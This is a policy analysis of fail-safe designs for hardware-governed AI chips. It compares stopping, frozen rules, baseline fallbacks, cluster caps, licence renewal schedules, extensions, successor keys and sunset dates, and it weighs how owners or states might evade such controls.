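Letting PCs run on after the June deadline for new Secure Boot certificates probably spared many people serious trouble. When the deadline passed, a meaningful number of PCs were still not ready, according to Windows Latest, and incompatible firmware blocked the change on some of them. HP admitted that some of its April firmware updates had left commercial laptops and workstations stuck in a loop of requests for a recovery key. Microsoft paused the rollout on combinations of device and firmware that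 caused trouble. If Secure Boot had been fail-closed, all the unready machines would have stopped on a fixed day, many through no fault of their owners. Instead, Microsoft could keep installing the new certificates for months afterwards.

Microsoft also had working replacement keys, which an authority that had lost all its keys would not. PCs that will never get the new certificates are a closer comparison. Dell is not updating the firmware of platforms whose service life ended before 2026, and HP excludes commercial PCs from 2018 or earlier. Windows 10 machines outside Microsoft's extended-support programme will not get the certificates either. All of these PCs may keep starting up under the old lists until the hardware fails.

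The comparison also makes frozen rules look better than they should, because Secure Boot mostly protects the owner, who has every reason to want its updates. Even so, some owners don't get the full benefit of those updates. Early in 2026 the security company Kaspersky found a bootkit called BlackX in a spying campaign against diplomatic organisations in Central Asia. Infobae's *Actualizar Windows no parece suficiente* (2026) explains that the flaw BlackX exploits remains open even on PCs with Microsoft's patch, because administrators must complete further steps by hand. The attackers already had administrator rights on the machines, and in the case Kaspersky investigated, its software stopped BlackX from going further. For one Secure Boot flaw, Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* says that Windows updates have included the fixes since July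 2024 but don't turn them on by default. The full fix revokes old boot managers, which could cause problems on some devices.

A machine that runs for too long without updates may also lose the ability to get them. In May and June 2027, certificates that PCs use to connect to Windows Update will expire. Mynavi News' *Windows Updateの証明書が2027年に期限切れ、影響を受けるOSと対処方法* (2026) reports that PCs without the new certificates will be unable to get any updates through the service, though the owner of a supported PC may be able to fix this by downloading the right update manually. A chip that might spend years with rules that can't be updated would need a similar manual method, and the keys for it would have to last as long as the chip.

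### Updates that only loosen

"The last valid rules" can mean the last rules the authority signed or the last rules the chip installed. A chip can only enforce the rules it has installed. If those rules never expire, the chip's owner can refuse any update without penalty, so they will tend to accept only updates that give them more freedom.

Suppose the authority changes the cap on training runs once a year, measured in some convenient unit:

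| Year | Cap the authority signs | Cap on a chip made in year 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 50 | 300 |
| 4 | 200 | 300 |
| 5 | 400 | 400 |

The owner installs the looser rules in years 2 and 5 and ignores the tighter ones in between. If c<sub>t</sub> is the cap signed in year t, the chip's cap after t years is max(c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>t</sub>), the highest signed since it left the factory. When updates are voluntary, later authorities can therefore loosen the rules on existing chips but not tighten them.

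Rollback protection, a standard security feature, does not change this. It prevents a chip from returning to an older version of its software, but does not make it accept a newer one.

The ratchet can hurt owners too. An authority that knows it cannot lower the cap later will be slow to raise it, so it may keep the cap at 100 in year 2 even if 300 looks safe.

New chips could ship with the tighter rules installed. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for the most advanced development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out. A tighter rule could therefore take three or four years to cover most of the computing power that matters, and owners of older chips would have an advantage in the meantime.

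The owner's right to refuse updates also protects a buyer from a hostile authority. If a chip had to accept every signed update, a foreign government could switch it off by setting its cap to zero. Letting the owner refuse prevents this, but it also stops the government from tightening the rules for good reasons.

| Objection | No switch | Lapsing restrictions | Frozen rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
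| Losing the keys stops the chip | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A foreign authority can cut off the owner | Survives | Survives if owners can refuse updates | Survives if owners can refuse updates |
| Owners can escape limits by blocking messages | Has no limits to escape | Fails, since every limit goes | Survives for existing limits, fails for tighter ones |
| Nobody can tighten the rules later | Fails, having no rules | Fails, since owners can wait for the lapse | Fails if owners can refuse updates |

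Even an owner who accepts a tighter rule may want to install it last. Suppose three states agree to halve the cap on training runs. Whichever state updates its chips last can train larger models than the other two until it does, so each has a reason to wait. Petrie and Aarne's design allows conditional updates, so the states could write the new cap to take effect only after all three have proved that they installed it. Installing first would then be safe, but a state that preferred the old cap could still keep it in force for everyone by never installing the new one.

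Delay is also a problem for security fixes. Petrie warned that owners can leave a flaw open by never installing the repair. In an outage, even willing owners can't install one, because nobody can sign it. Frozen rules may then bind owners only until somebody finds a serious flaw and tells others how to exploit it.

A cap can also weaken without any flaw. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, a cap frozen for four years would end up permitting models that would originally have needed 16 times as much computing power. The rules would still work as written, but they would no longer prevent what they were meant to prevent.

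Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to limit how long each update lasts, which would restore the authority's power to tighten the rules and fix flaws. But the owner would again depend on the next signature, and the chip would again need an instruction for what to do if that signature did not come.

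## The case for chips that fall back to limited use

The flexHEG designers suggest that a chip whose rules have expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of stopping. This second set of rules is stricter and never expires.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that uses its own clock to tell when a ruleset has expired. If the owner has not installed a successor by then, the chip either locks down or reverts to the baseline. Petrie and colleagues add that a chip could also revert when its licence runs out. The chip can switch without receiving a message, even if no custodians remain.

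An owner who blocks messages to the chip therefore ends up under stricter rules, rather than keeping the old ones as they would if the rules were frozen. The drawback is that a thief gets the baseline too. A smuggler with 10,000 chips could not easily combine them for a large training run, but might still make good money by renting them out in small groups.

Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because it guarantees owners some kinds of computation that the authority can never take away. Whoever controls the licences could otherwise shut down any owner at will, but with a baseline they can only confine the owner to it. Aarne and Petrie add that nobody could then censor small AI models everywhere. Unlike a bill of rights, however, the baseline cannot be amended or reinterpreted, because chips apply it mechanically and owners need not update it.

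The series would allow computation that is too small to be dangerous or specifically known to be safe. It also mentions slowing the chip down and giving research chips a different default from other chips. These options would affect users very differently. Three useful test cases are a hospital that uses an AI model to read scans on eight chips of its own, a cloud service that runs models for millions of customers, and a project training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on tens of thousands of chips.

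### Small clusters

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Running a finished model (inference) takes far fewer. A rule that let chips work freely in small groups, but limited the data they could exchange with anything outside the group, would therefore restrict large-scale training the most.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed such a limit in 2024 and called it a "fixed set". They wanted to stop buyers from combining many consumer chips into a supercomputer, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe both the fixed set and a more flexible alternative, an adjustable cap. In a fixed set, chips come assembled into a pod, and each exchanges data at high speed only with the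 others in its pod. Under an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many other chips it can partner with, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can change that limit.

A fixed set needs no further signature to stay in force, so losing the keys does not affect it, but it restricts the owner even when the keys are available. A baseline would work more like an adjustable cap that drops to a built-in minimum when the authorisation expires. Until then, the owner could build clusters as large as the current ruleset allowed.

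To apply the cap, a chip has to know which other chips it is working with. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the series, give a procedure for this:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which.
2. The guarantee processor on each chip looks up the public keys of its partners.
3. It generates a random session key, encrypts it with those public keys and sends it to the partners.
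4. From then on it encrypts everything the chip sends, so that only the partners can read it.

For step 2, the processor can either ask an outside governance system to approve the cluster or use a table stored on the device. A fallback has to use the table, because the governance system may be what has failed. The table would have to list any replacement chips in advance, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a pod could securely accept replacements. If, say, 5% of chips failed each year and nobody could authorise new ones, a group of 72 would shrink to about 56 after five years.

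Questions and answers still have to pass in and out of the group, so the processor must also limit how much data crosses the group's boundary. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic between two machines with two GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Summarising text, generating images and making short videos all stayed below 1 megabyte a second, although image generation reached about 0.7. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

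Loading a model onto the chips did exceed that limit. A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each would take about 39 hours to load through such a link, so the hospital would want its own copy stored inside the group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a physical switch that opens a fast connection periodically, for example every 48 hours. This would solve the loading problem but also let separate groups exchange training results every two days.

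### What 72 chips can do in a month

A convenient cap is 72 chips, which is one rack of a recent Nvidia system. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an untested design for limiting data-centre traffic, puts the useful speed of such a rack at 2.88 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A 30-day month has about 2.59 million seconds, so the rack can perform

2.88 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 2.59 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 7.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a month.

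Lucid's reference figure for a frontier training run is 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which would take the rack about 110 years. Even a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size above which a US executive order once required developers to report a model, would take 11 years. The rack's speed is a rough estimate, but the frontier run would be impractical even at twice that speed.

That is for one rack, but an owner with 1,340 racks, or about 96,000 chips, would have enough computing power to finish in a month if the racks could work together efficiently. The number of chips in each group therefore matters less than how well the limit on outside traffic stops the groups from working together.

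Lucid recommends 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second for each rack, which is 125 times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin considered. The difference matters because DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips learn separately and combine their results only occasionally, reduces the traffic between machines. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the machines combine results every 500 steps, this traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

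They also estimated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. One exchange of results would come to about 1.3 terabytes, and a training step might take ten seconds, so 500 steps would take about 83 minutes. If racks trained a model of this size with DiLoCo, the two limits would have very different effects:

| Limit per rack | Time to send one exchange | Multiple of the 83 minutes spent training |
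| --- | --- | --- |
| 125 megabytes a second | about 3 hours | about 2 |
| 1 megabyte a second | about 15½ days | about 270 |

With the looser limit, the run might take two or three times as long, plus whatever it lost because the racks trained separately. That would inconvenience a determined state but hardly stop it. The stricter limit would make the run hopeless unless the owner found a way to send much less data. Lucid's design is meant for models much larger than today's, too large to fit in one rack during training. It also adds a router that sends each request to a random rack, but the router is outside the chip, so a fallback that has to work without outside help could not rely on it.

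An owner might also get around the limit without sending much data. Petrie and colleagues note that separate groups of chips could each train one part of a larger system, and the chips could not easily detect this. They expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model. O'Gara and colleagues worry more about tampering, because a few compromised chips could relay training results between groups. An owner could therefore defeat a cluster cap for many chips by breaking into a few, whereas they would have to break Petrie's thousands of locks on every chip.

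These weaknesses will probably grow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says that fixed sets offer a modest benefit in the near term but that their long-term value is doubtful, because methods for training across separate sites are improving quickly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that the limits might also inadvertently affect other workloads. One example would be a weather simulation that a customer runs on hundreds of rented, linked chips.

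### Workloads signed in advance

The weather simulation could continue if the authority had signed it beforehand as safe. Petrie and colleagues would let a chip under the baseline run such workloads even in clusters too large to be allowed arbitrary ones. Their examples are common simulations and a specific AI model with specific safeguards.

The chip must then identify exactly what it is running. Checking a file's signature is easy, but the guarantee processor must also confirm that the accelerator is executing that file and nothing else. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could declare every operation in advance and that the processor could recompute a random sample of the results.

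A full declaration in advance suits programs that always follow the same path. In a mixture of experts, a common type of model, the path varies because each input goes to a few of the model's many sub-networks. The processor would therefore have to check each operation as it happened, which Petrie and Aarne say requires significant research.

If the authority signed the hospital's model before the outage, the hospital could keep using it for a while, but the signature would cover only that version. If the supplier then corrected an error in how the model read scans, the corrected version would be a new workload, and nobody could sign it during the outage. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites whose operators choose similar restrictions, with fixed software, limited connections and tightly controlled physical access. It says operators could build these sites today with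 proven technology, but that the constraints limit their general use.

Signing might also make outages rarer. Petrie and colleagues point out that if authorities signed most popular models and other common workloads, most inference chips could run without a licence all the time, and mainly developers would need one. In that case, most owners might not notice when the signatures stopped. The fallback would also be in daily use, so engineers would probably find its faults before an emergency.

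Somebody would still have to decide who may sign. If states could approve workloads for themselves, they could undermine the rules they had agreed with others.

### Slower chips and separate defaults

Throttling needs much simpler measurements. Petrie and Aarne mention a minimal version of the rules that partly slows the accelerator and nobody can revoke. O'Gara and colleagues list quantities a chip could meter, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. A chip that already counts cycles for its licence has much of what it needs for throttling.

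But throttling everything equally slows the hospital as much as the frontier project, and a rich owner could make up for the loss by using more chips. Throttling only the traffic between chips would target large-scale training, which would make it a kind of cluster cap.

Aarne and Petrie also consider separate defaults. Research chips would stop if the approvers could not agree, while chips used for deployment, particularly in critical systems, would revert to a baseline that prevented research. Because the same GPU can do both jobs, each chip would have to be labelled for one or the other, either at the factory or later through a signed setting. Owners who expected trouble would ask for the deployment label because its default is gentler. The baseline on those chips would therefore have to block research through a cluster cap or a list of signed workloads. Neither would fully separate research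 from deployment, because developers also use finished models to write code and generate training data.

| Fallback | What the chip must measure | Hospital | Cloud service | Frontier project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of up to 72 chips with little outside traffic | Which chips it works with, and how much data leaves the group | Works normally | Runs models that fit on 72 chips, loses larger jobs | Loses its main run, keeps small experiments |
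| Workloads signed in advance | Exactly which program and model it is running | Works if its model is on the list | Runs listed models, but not customers' own programs | Stops |
| One tenth of normal speed | Its own operations or clock cycles | Waits 30 seconds for a scan that took three | Loses most of its capacity | Needs 30 months for a three-month run |
| Research chips stop, deployment chips revert | Its own label, and whatever its baseline requires | Works within the baseline | Works within the baseline | Stops |

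### Permissions that nobody can take back

Better engineering may solve some of these problems, such as how to replace broken chips, check mixtures of experts and keep compromised chips from acting as bridges. Other problems come with any permission that nobody can revoke, however good the hardware is.

Petrie and Aarne call it a major downside that nobody could patch a security flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation. Owners would not willingly fix a flaw they were exploiting, and forcing them to would require a penalty worse than the fallback, such as stopping the chip. Engineers can make flaws less likely by keeping the fallback's code short and proving mathematically that it does what it should, but they cannot guarantee that any remaining flaw will be fixed.

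Signed models have the same problem. Petrie and colleagues concede that people may not learn how dangerous a model is until long after its release. A permanent signature would let a dangerous model keep running with the safeguards it had when it was signed. The authority could instead approve each model for five years, but then the hospital's model would stop if its approval expired during a long outage.

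Deciding how much the baseline should allow is also hard, as Petrie and Aarne admit. If it allows a lot, owners hardly need a licence and the authority gains little by withholding one. If it allows very little, limited use is hardly better than a stop. Better hardware helps, because a good cluster cap can let the hospital keep working while still blocking the frontier project. But Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would not accept being indefinitely unable to do frontier research, and a baseline strict enough to prevent that research affects it in the same way as a stop.

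A cap in the baseline would loosen as algorithms improve, just as a frozen cap does. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, adds that an AI capability, once demonstrated, tends to get cheaper to reproduce as knowledge spreads. If we again assume that the computation needed halves every year, a training job that would take one rack 110 years today would take about three and a half years if it started when the rack was five years old. The baseline might speed this up, since the small experiments it permits could include research into more efficient algorithms.

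Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the problem but reply that older chips with no controls will cause it anyway. Their reply is fair while those chips make up much of the world's computing power, but will become less so as they wear out. A manufacturer could build in a cap that shrinks on a fixed timetable, but would have to guess the rate of progress years ahead. A 72-chip cap that halved every year would fall to four chips after four years, too few for the hospital's eight-chip system.

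The first governed chips may have no baseline. Aarne and Petrie think one would be very challenging to implement in early versions of the hardware but could perhaps be added later. Adding a baseline to chips already in use would take a signed update, so those chips would need some other default in the meantime. If the custodians lost their keys before signing that update, the chips would keep that default permanently.

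## Licence terms, extensions, successor keys and sunset dates

A chip stops, runs on or falls back when its authorisation expires. Several proposals try to delay that expiry, or to ensure that someone can still sign a new authorisation before it happens.

### The time left after a missed renewal

Suppose a licence expires T days after the authority signs it, and the owner renews it every r days, where r is less than T. If the authority signs a licence on day 0 and then closes, the owner's next request, on day r, goes unanswered. The chip runs until day T, so it has T − r days left after the first missed renewal.

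Suppose the signing office closes for 42 days, perhaps because a legislature has failed to pass a budget, and a chip's licence is due for renewal on the first day. With a 90-day licence renewed every 30 days, the chip has 60 days left and keeps running throughout the closure. With a 30-day licence renewed every week, it has 23 days left and then stands idle for 19.

| Licence term (T) | Renewed every (r) | Days left after the first missed renewal | Stop during a 42-day closure |
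| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 | None |
| 90 days | 60 days | 30 | 12 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 23 | 19 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 0 | 42 days |

The last row is Buterin's weekly signature, if each one lasted exactly a week.

These are worst cases. An owner who renewed just before the office closed would have the full T days. With a 30-day licence, a 42-day closure would then cause a stop of only 12 days, though no renewal schedule could avoid a stop entirely.

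For the regulator, the same days are a delay. If it refuses a monthly renewal of a 90-day licence, the chip works for another 60 days. If it decides between renewals, it must also wait for the next one to fall due, so the delay can reach 90 days. A thief can steal chips just after a renewal and use them for T days, while an honest owner can count on only T − r.

Renewing more often narrows that gap. With daily renewal, a 30-day licence guarantees the owner 29 days and gives a thief at most 30. But it also requires more signing. For a million chips with one licence each, daily renewal takes a million signatures a day, compared with about 143,000 for weekly renewal. Petrie and Aarne point out that frequent renewal also burdens operators, especially those who keep their chips off the internet. They suggest a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction, so that licences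 can enter a secure site but nothing can leave by the same path. This would work for licences that name a chip by its ID, but not for Petrie's random-number blocks, because their nonces have to leave the site before anybody can sign.

The licence term also determines how long an owner can put off new rules. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence state the oldest firmware version that may use it, so that a chip with outdated rules could not accept a new licence. An owner with a three-month licence could then put off an update for up to three months.

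Other systems that renew credentials automatically leave a fairly small reserve of time between starting a renewal and expiry. *Atlas* (2026), a design for giving internet-connected devices their own certificates, uses certificates that last 90 days and starts renewing them 30 days before they expire. In *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026), a device's permission lasts 24 hours and its software requests a new one when a quarter of that time remains, which leaves six hours for repairs. With the same proportions in reserve, a chip licence would have to last between 126 and 168 days to get through a 42-day closure of the regulator's office. Those systems mainly have to survive server failures, but a regulator's office can close for reasons that engineers cannot fix, so copying their renewal schedules would probably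 leave chips with too little time.

Petrie and colleagues note that a chip could require a licence only for particular actions. A chip might therefore hold a 180-day licence for running finished models and a 14-day licence for large training runs. A hospital could keep running its models through a long closure, and a regulator alarmed by a training run could end it within two weeks. The chip would have to tell the two activities apart, which is as hard here as it is for a baseline ruleset.

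### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that licences expire on a date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also allows a licence to grant a fixed number of arithmetic operations, and Petrie's licences grant clock cycles. A 30-day allowance would last 60 days on a chip that works half the time. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator might secretly leave a chip idle to save up its allowance, and suggest usage reports as a remedy. If an authority granted 30 days' worth of cycles every week, each chip would soon build up a large reserve. To keep the reserve at 30 days, the authority would have to replace only the cycles the chip had used.

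Renewal may require reports from the chip as well as a signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that chips might have to report their activity or location before they get a new licence, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would require governed hardware to prove its compliance at regular intervals. An owner could then miss a renewal because of a fault in the reporting system, even if the signing office was working normally. The T − r days would therefore also have to allow time to repair the reporting system.

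Hardware can rule out very short licence terms. In Petrie's off-switch design, some blocks count their licences by burning one memory bit for each, and 2,000 bits are enough for a licence a day over five years. Each block that uses no cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50. Petrie assumes monthly licences for these blocks, or roughly 100 over five years allowing for some restarts, which would expose half the secret. Daily licences would reveal about 91,000 bits, so each block would have to store roughly 180,000 to keep half of them secret. A chip with both kinds of block would stop when the shorter licence ran out, so adding monthly blocks to a chip with daily ones would not let the owner run it any longer.

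Whatever the term, the chip should not need to contact anybody while it works. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, make this a rule of their design. Their paper models how people affected by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could decide together whether it may keep running. It separates two processes:

- A slow process runs online once per period. People pay into a fund for the agent or a fund against it, and if the agent has enough support, the authority signs a licence that names the model and sets a computing budget and an expiry date.
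- A fast process runs on the chip, offline. It checks each use against the budget and halts the agent when the budget or the time runs out.

An outage in the middle of a period therefore has no effect. But a licence in this scheme ends exactly when the next decision is due, which makes r equal to T. If the signature came a day late, the agent would stop for a day. Letting the periods overlap would fix this, but an agent could then keep running for a while after people had decided against it.

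### Spare licences and staggered dates

An owner could also keep spare licences. With s unused licences in reserve, a chip can run for (T − r) + sT after a missed renewal, rather than T − r. With 30-day licences renewed weekly, one spare extends this time from 23 days to 53, so the 42-day closure would not stop the chip. An owner who is refused renewal could also compute for those 53 days. A 60-day licence renewed weekly would have the same effect.

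Spare licences have two practical advantages over a longer licence. First, in the firmware design, a chip that loses power forfeits only the licence in use. Second, someone other than the owner can hold the spares. An authority could leave a month's licences with a court or an embassy, which would release them only if the signing office had closed. Petrie objected to stockpiles because owners could use them to defy a refusal, and this arrangement would answer that objection as long as the holder was honest. Petrie's firmware paper leaves the number of licences per chip open, but Petrie says the regulator should choose a number that saves owners needless work and still lets it halt chips in an emergency.

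Staggering the renewal dates spreads a stop over several days without lengthening any licence. If chips on the 30-day schedule renew on different days of the week, they begin to stop 23 days into the closure, about a seventh of them each day, and all are idle by day 30. The average chip loses 15½ days. If all the chips renewed together, each would lose between 12 and 19 days, depending on when the closure began. Staggering keeps the average loss the same whenever the closure begins. It also gives some warning, since a few stopped chips may persuade officials to act while most are still running.

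Staggered expiry dates don't help a large training run. It needs thousands of chips at once, so if their dates differ, it halts when the first group's licences expire. An owner would want all the chips in a cluster to share a date, with the dates staggered between clusters. States that agreed to pause frontier training might object even to that, because on the 90-day schedule one state's cluster could keep training for up to 30 days after another's had stopped. A common date for the largest clusters and staggered dates for the rest would probably work better.

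### Fewer signatures to extend than to change

Longer licence terms help only if the custodians eventually sign something. Aarne and Petrie propose lowering the number of signatures needed to keep the old rules when custodians disagree about new ones.

In the basic proposal, the approvers are major states or groups of states, and the factory installs their public keys in each guarantee processor. All the approvers must sign a new ruleset. Each ruleset expires after a set period, for example three months. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly, and later ones could last longer or shorter depending on how fast AI was changing. Before a ruleset expires, a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can sign an extension, which prolongs the current rules without changing them. This prevents any one approver from stopping every chip by rejecting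 the next ruleset.

Extensions also help with lost keys. If three approvers must all sign new rules and one loses its key, nobody can change the rules on existing chips again. If an extension needs only two signatures, the other two approvers can keep those chips running. This is much like freezing the rules, except that the approvers must choose to sign another extension every three months. If the whole signing authority disappears, nobody can sign an extension either.

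With three approvers, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who must be missing or unwilling before the chips stop | Approvers who could extend in secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | Any one |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | None, since all three take part |

Chandra and colleagues propose a model with a similar asymmetry, in which supporters need a larger lead over objectors to start an agent than to keep it running. If the required leads were 50 and 20, for instance, a lead of 30 would let a running agent continue but would not start a stopped one. They chose this gap to keep the agent from switching on and off as support fluctuates. Unlike an extension in flexHEG, continuing also requires a minimum level of support, so the agent stops if hardly anybody takes part.

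If the rules were extended many times, they would become outdated. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a full update might require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust one setting within a range agreed beforehand. For example, if the approvers had agreed that the cap on training runs could move between 50 and 100, a smaller majority could lower it during a deadlock. The setting would also have to expire, or owners could decline the lower cap.

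### Staying on the old rules in secret

The middle column of the table argues for requiring few signatures, and the last column argues for requiring many. Aarne and Petrie describe the abuse that the last column refers to. With three states, and extensions that need only one signature, it could go as follows:

1. The current ruleset caps training runs at 100 units. New evidence of danger persuades all three states to sign a ruleset with a cap of 50.
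2. All three install the new ruleset in the data centres that the others know about.
3. One state leaves the old ruleset on the chips in another data centre and secretly signs an extension for them.
4. Those chips check the extension and find it valid. Nothing on them shows that a newer ruleset exists, because nobody has delivered it.
5. The state signs another extension every three months and trains models that the other two have given up.

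The state has used its own key for a permitted purpose, and nobody has broken into a chip or stolen a key. The others cannot find the signature unless they get access to the chips.

Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies. One is to require more signatures for an extension, so that a state needs accomplices to get one. With only three approvers, however, requiring two signatures lets any two threaten the third with a shutdown. They add that some people might welcome this threat as a way to make a reluctant state accept more safety or a fairer division of benefits.

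Another remedy is to have chips prove remotely which version they are running, with rollback protection to stop them from switching back. This works for chips that their owners present for checking, but a state could claim that it had lost 5,000 chips in transit and then run them in a secret data centre. The remedy therefore needs inspectors and customs officers to keep a reliable count of chips.

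The last remedy restricts the signer. Each approver would keep its private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number or date everything it signed and keep a record of it. After signing the new ruleset, the processor would refuse to extend the old one for the same period. If a state tried to get around this by extending the old ruleset first, the processor would refuse to sign the new one for those months, and the other states would want to know why. Gaps in the published numbers could also reveal that a state had signed something privately.

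Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, but keeping a single record across several devices looks difficult. Petrie recommended several backups of each key, in different regions. If each backup device kept its own record, a state could sign the new ruleset with one device and the extension with another. A shared record would prevent this, but it is hard to arrange for a backup in a sealed vault, and harder after a fire has destroyed the main device. Petrie and Aarne say that proving an update was never signed would probably also take evidence from every device that holds the key. Keeping fewer copies therefore makes a state easier to trust but more likely to lose its key.

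If none of these remedies were ready, the designers could at least limit the damage by having the chip count extensions. A ruleset that lasted three months and allowed two extensions of the same length would end after nine months at the latest. The extensions would give honest states six more months to settle a dispute, but would also give a cheating state that extra time.

### Successors who are already on the chip

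Extensions fail when too few of the original custodians can sign. The chip must then accept somebody else.

An orderly handover to successor keys is fairly simple. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the chip stores a list of authorised signers and their public keys, and accepts an update if at least k different signers on the list have validly signed it. An update can also replace the list or change k, so retiring custodians can be replaced as long as k custodians on the current list can still sign. A treaty could require a new list every few years, so that no key has to last as long as the chips.

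A successor key is a backup in case the old custodians fail to act in time. The factory installs a second public key alongside the first, and another body keeps the matching private key. If the chip accepted the second key at any time, a thief would need to steal only the less protected of the two private keys. The designer might therefore make the chip ignore the successor until it had received no messages from the main authority for, say, 180 days.

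The owner can fake that silence by keeping the main authority's messages away from the chip. The successor must still sign before control passes to it, so a false handover requires the two to collude. If the chip is fail-closed, they also lose the use of it from the end of its last licence until the end of the waiting period. With 30-day licences and a 180-day waiting period, 10,000 chips would be idle for 150 days, or 1.5 million chip-days. That should deter most commercial cheats, though probably not a state that wants permanent control. The chip would also need a clock that runs while it is stopped. The blocks in Petrie's off-switch cannot measure the 180 days, because they count only the operations they permit, and a stopped block permits none.

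Dormant recovery custodians would be a larger group than the regular custodians, with fewer powers. Suppose nine courts and scientific academies in different countries each hold a share of a recovery key, and any six can use it. The chip could accept only an extension of the current rules or a new list of regular custodians from them, so they could not loosen a cap.

An owner whom the regulator had refused would have a reason to tell these custodians that the regulator no longer existed, and so would a government that wanted to replace the regulator with friendlier people. The custodians would have to find out whether the regulator had gone silent by accident or by choice. They can do this better than the chip can, because they can telephone the regulator. Their rules should give the regulator time to object before they sign a recovery message. A later objection would be too late, because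 an owner who liked the message would deliver it to the chip and withhold the objection.

The hardest case is an authority that might come back. Two states that have been deadlocked for ten weeks may agree in the eleventh. If the recovery custodians have only signed extensions by then, the old authority can carry on as before, but if they have installed a new list of signers, its keys will no longer work. It therefore seems sensible to let the custodians extend the rules after a few weeks, but replace the signers only after a year or more, or once the states have formally dissolved the authority.

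### Instructions signed in advance

Successors and recovery custodians can lose their private keys. An authority could avoid this by signing an instruction while its own keys still work and leaving it with somebody for later use. The instruction might make chips accept a named successor, adopt the baseline, or stop requiring licences. It would stay valid even if the authority later dissolved and destroyed its keys.

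Whoever holds the instruction can trigger it falsely, and the authority cannot take it back. Any smuggler or owner who has been refused a licence would have reason to steal an instruction that frees every chip, while one that hands control to a named successor would mainly interest that successor. The authority could encrypt the instruction and divide the decryption key among several bodies, so that none could use it alone. Chandra and colleagues treat custody of the signing key as a major trust assumption, and mention that the key could be kept by an escrow agent, a trusted third party that holds something until agreed conditions are met. If the agent held an instruction instead of the key, it could do only what the instruction said.

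Dating the instruction is of limited help, because the authority would have to trust every holder to destroy the old one each year. Suppose the authority signs an instruction that takes effect in January 2030 and plans to replace it every year with a later-dated one. If any holder keeps the old instruction, it will take effect in 2030 even if the authority is still operating.

Petrie's random-number blocks could not use spare licences left in this way, because a licence must match a nonce that does not exist until the block generates it. The blocks would need an extra circuit that recognised a general release message. That message would open thousands of locks on every chip at once, creating the kind of single point of failure that the thousands of locks were meant to avoid.

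### What silence means

All these arrangements try to get a signature to the chip in time. A sunset date determines what happens if nobody signs or decides anything. A licence is a permission that expires, so the chip stops if everyone does nothing, which favours control. If the restriction expires instead, the chip can keep running without anyone having to act, which favours the owner.

Official documents usually follow neither pattern. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with the certification of aircraft software, criticises AI governance documents for staying valid indefinitely by default. It proposes that each document state which events end its validity, how long it can go without review, and who must start the review. A chip's clock could enforce the time limit, but the chip couldn't detect most of the events, so people would still have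 to watch for them.

A chip's sunset date has to be final. If the authority could postpone it with a signed message, owners would block the message, as they would any renewal of a restriction. Owners can't avoid a fixed date or bring it forward by unplugging a cable. But a smuggler could store stolen chips until the restrictions lapse, and owners would have a new reason to tamper with the chip's clock. They would want it to run fast to reach the sunset sooner, whereas an owner under a licence wants it to run slow.

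The sunset date could be the same for all chips or depend on each chip's age. A common date would release even chips made the month before. Releasing each chip seven years after manufacture would weaken the authority's control less, because the chip would probably be too old for frontier training by then, though old chips would still be useful in large numbers.

Neither Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act nor the earlier U.S. Senate version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) that Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced, has a sunset date for its basic requirement. A sunset in either would end a duty to verify where chips are, but it would not cause any chip to start or stop.

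A law that required licences would be different, because its sunset could conflict with the requirement built into the chips. Suppose Congress ordered chips to require licences and limited the order to ten years. After ten years, the regulator would lose its authority to sign licences, but the chips would still need them to run. The sunset would therefore shut down owners' hardware, even though it was meant to free them from the requirement.

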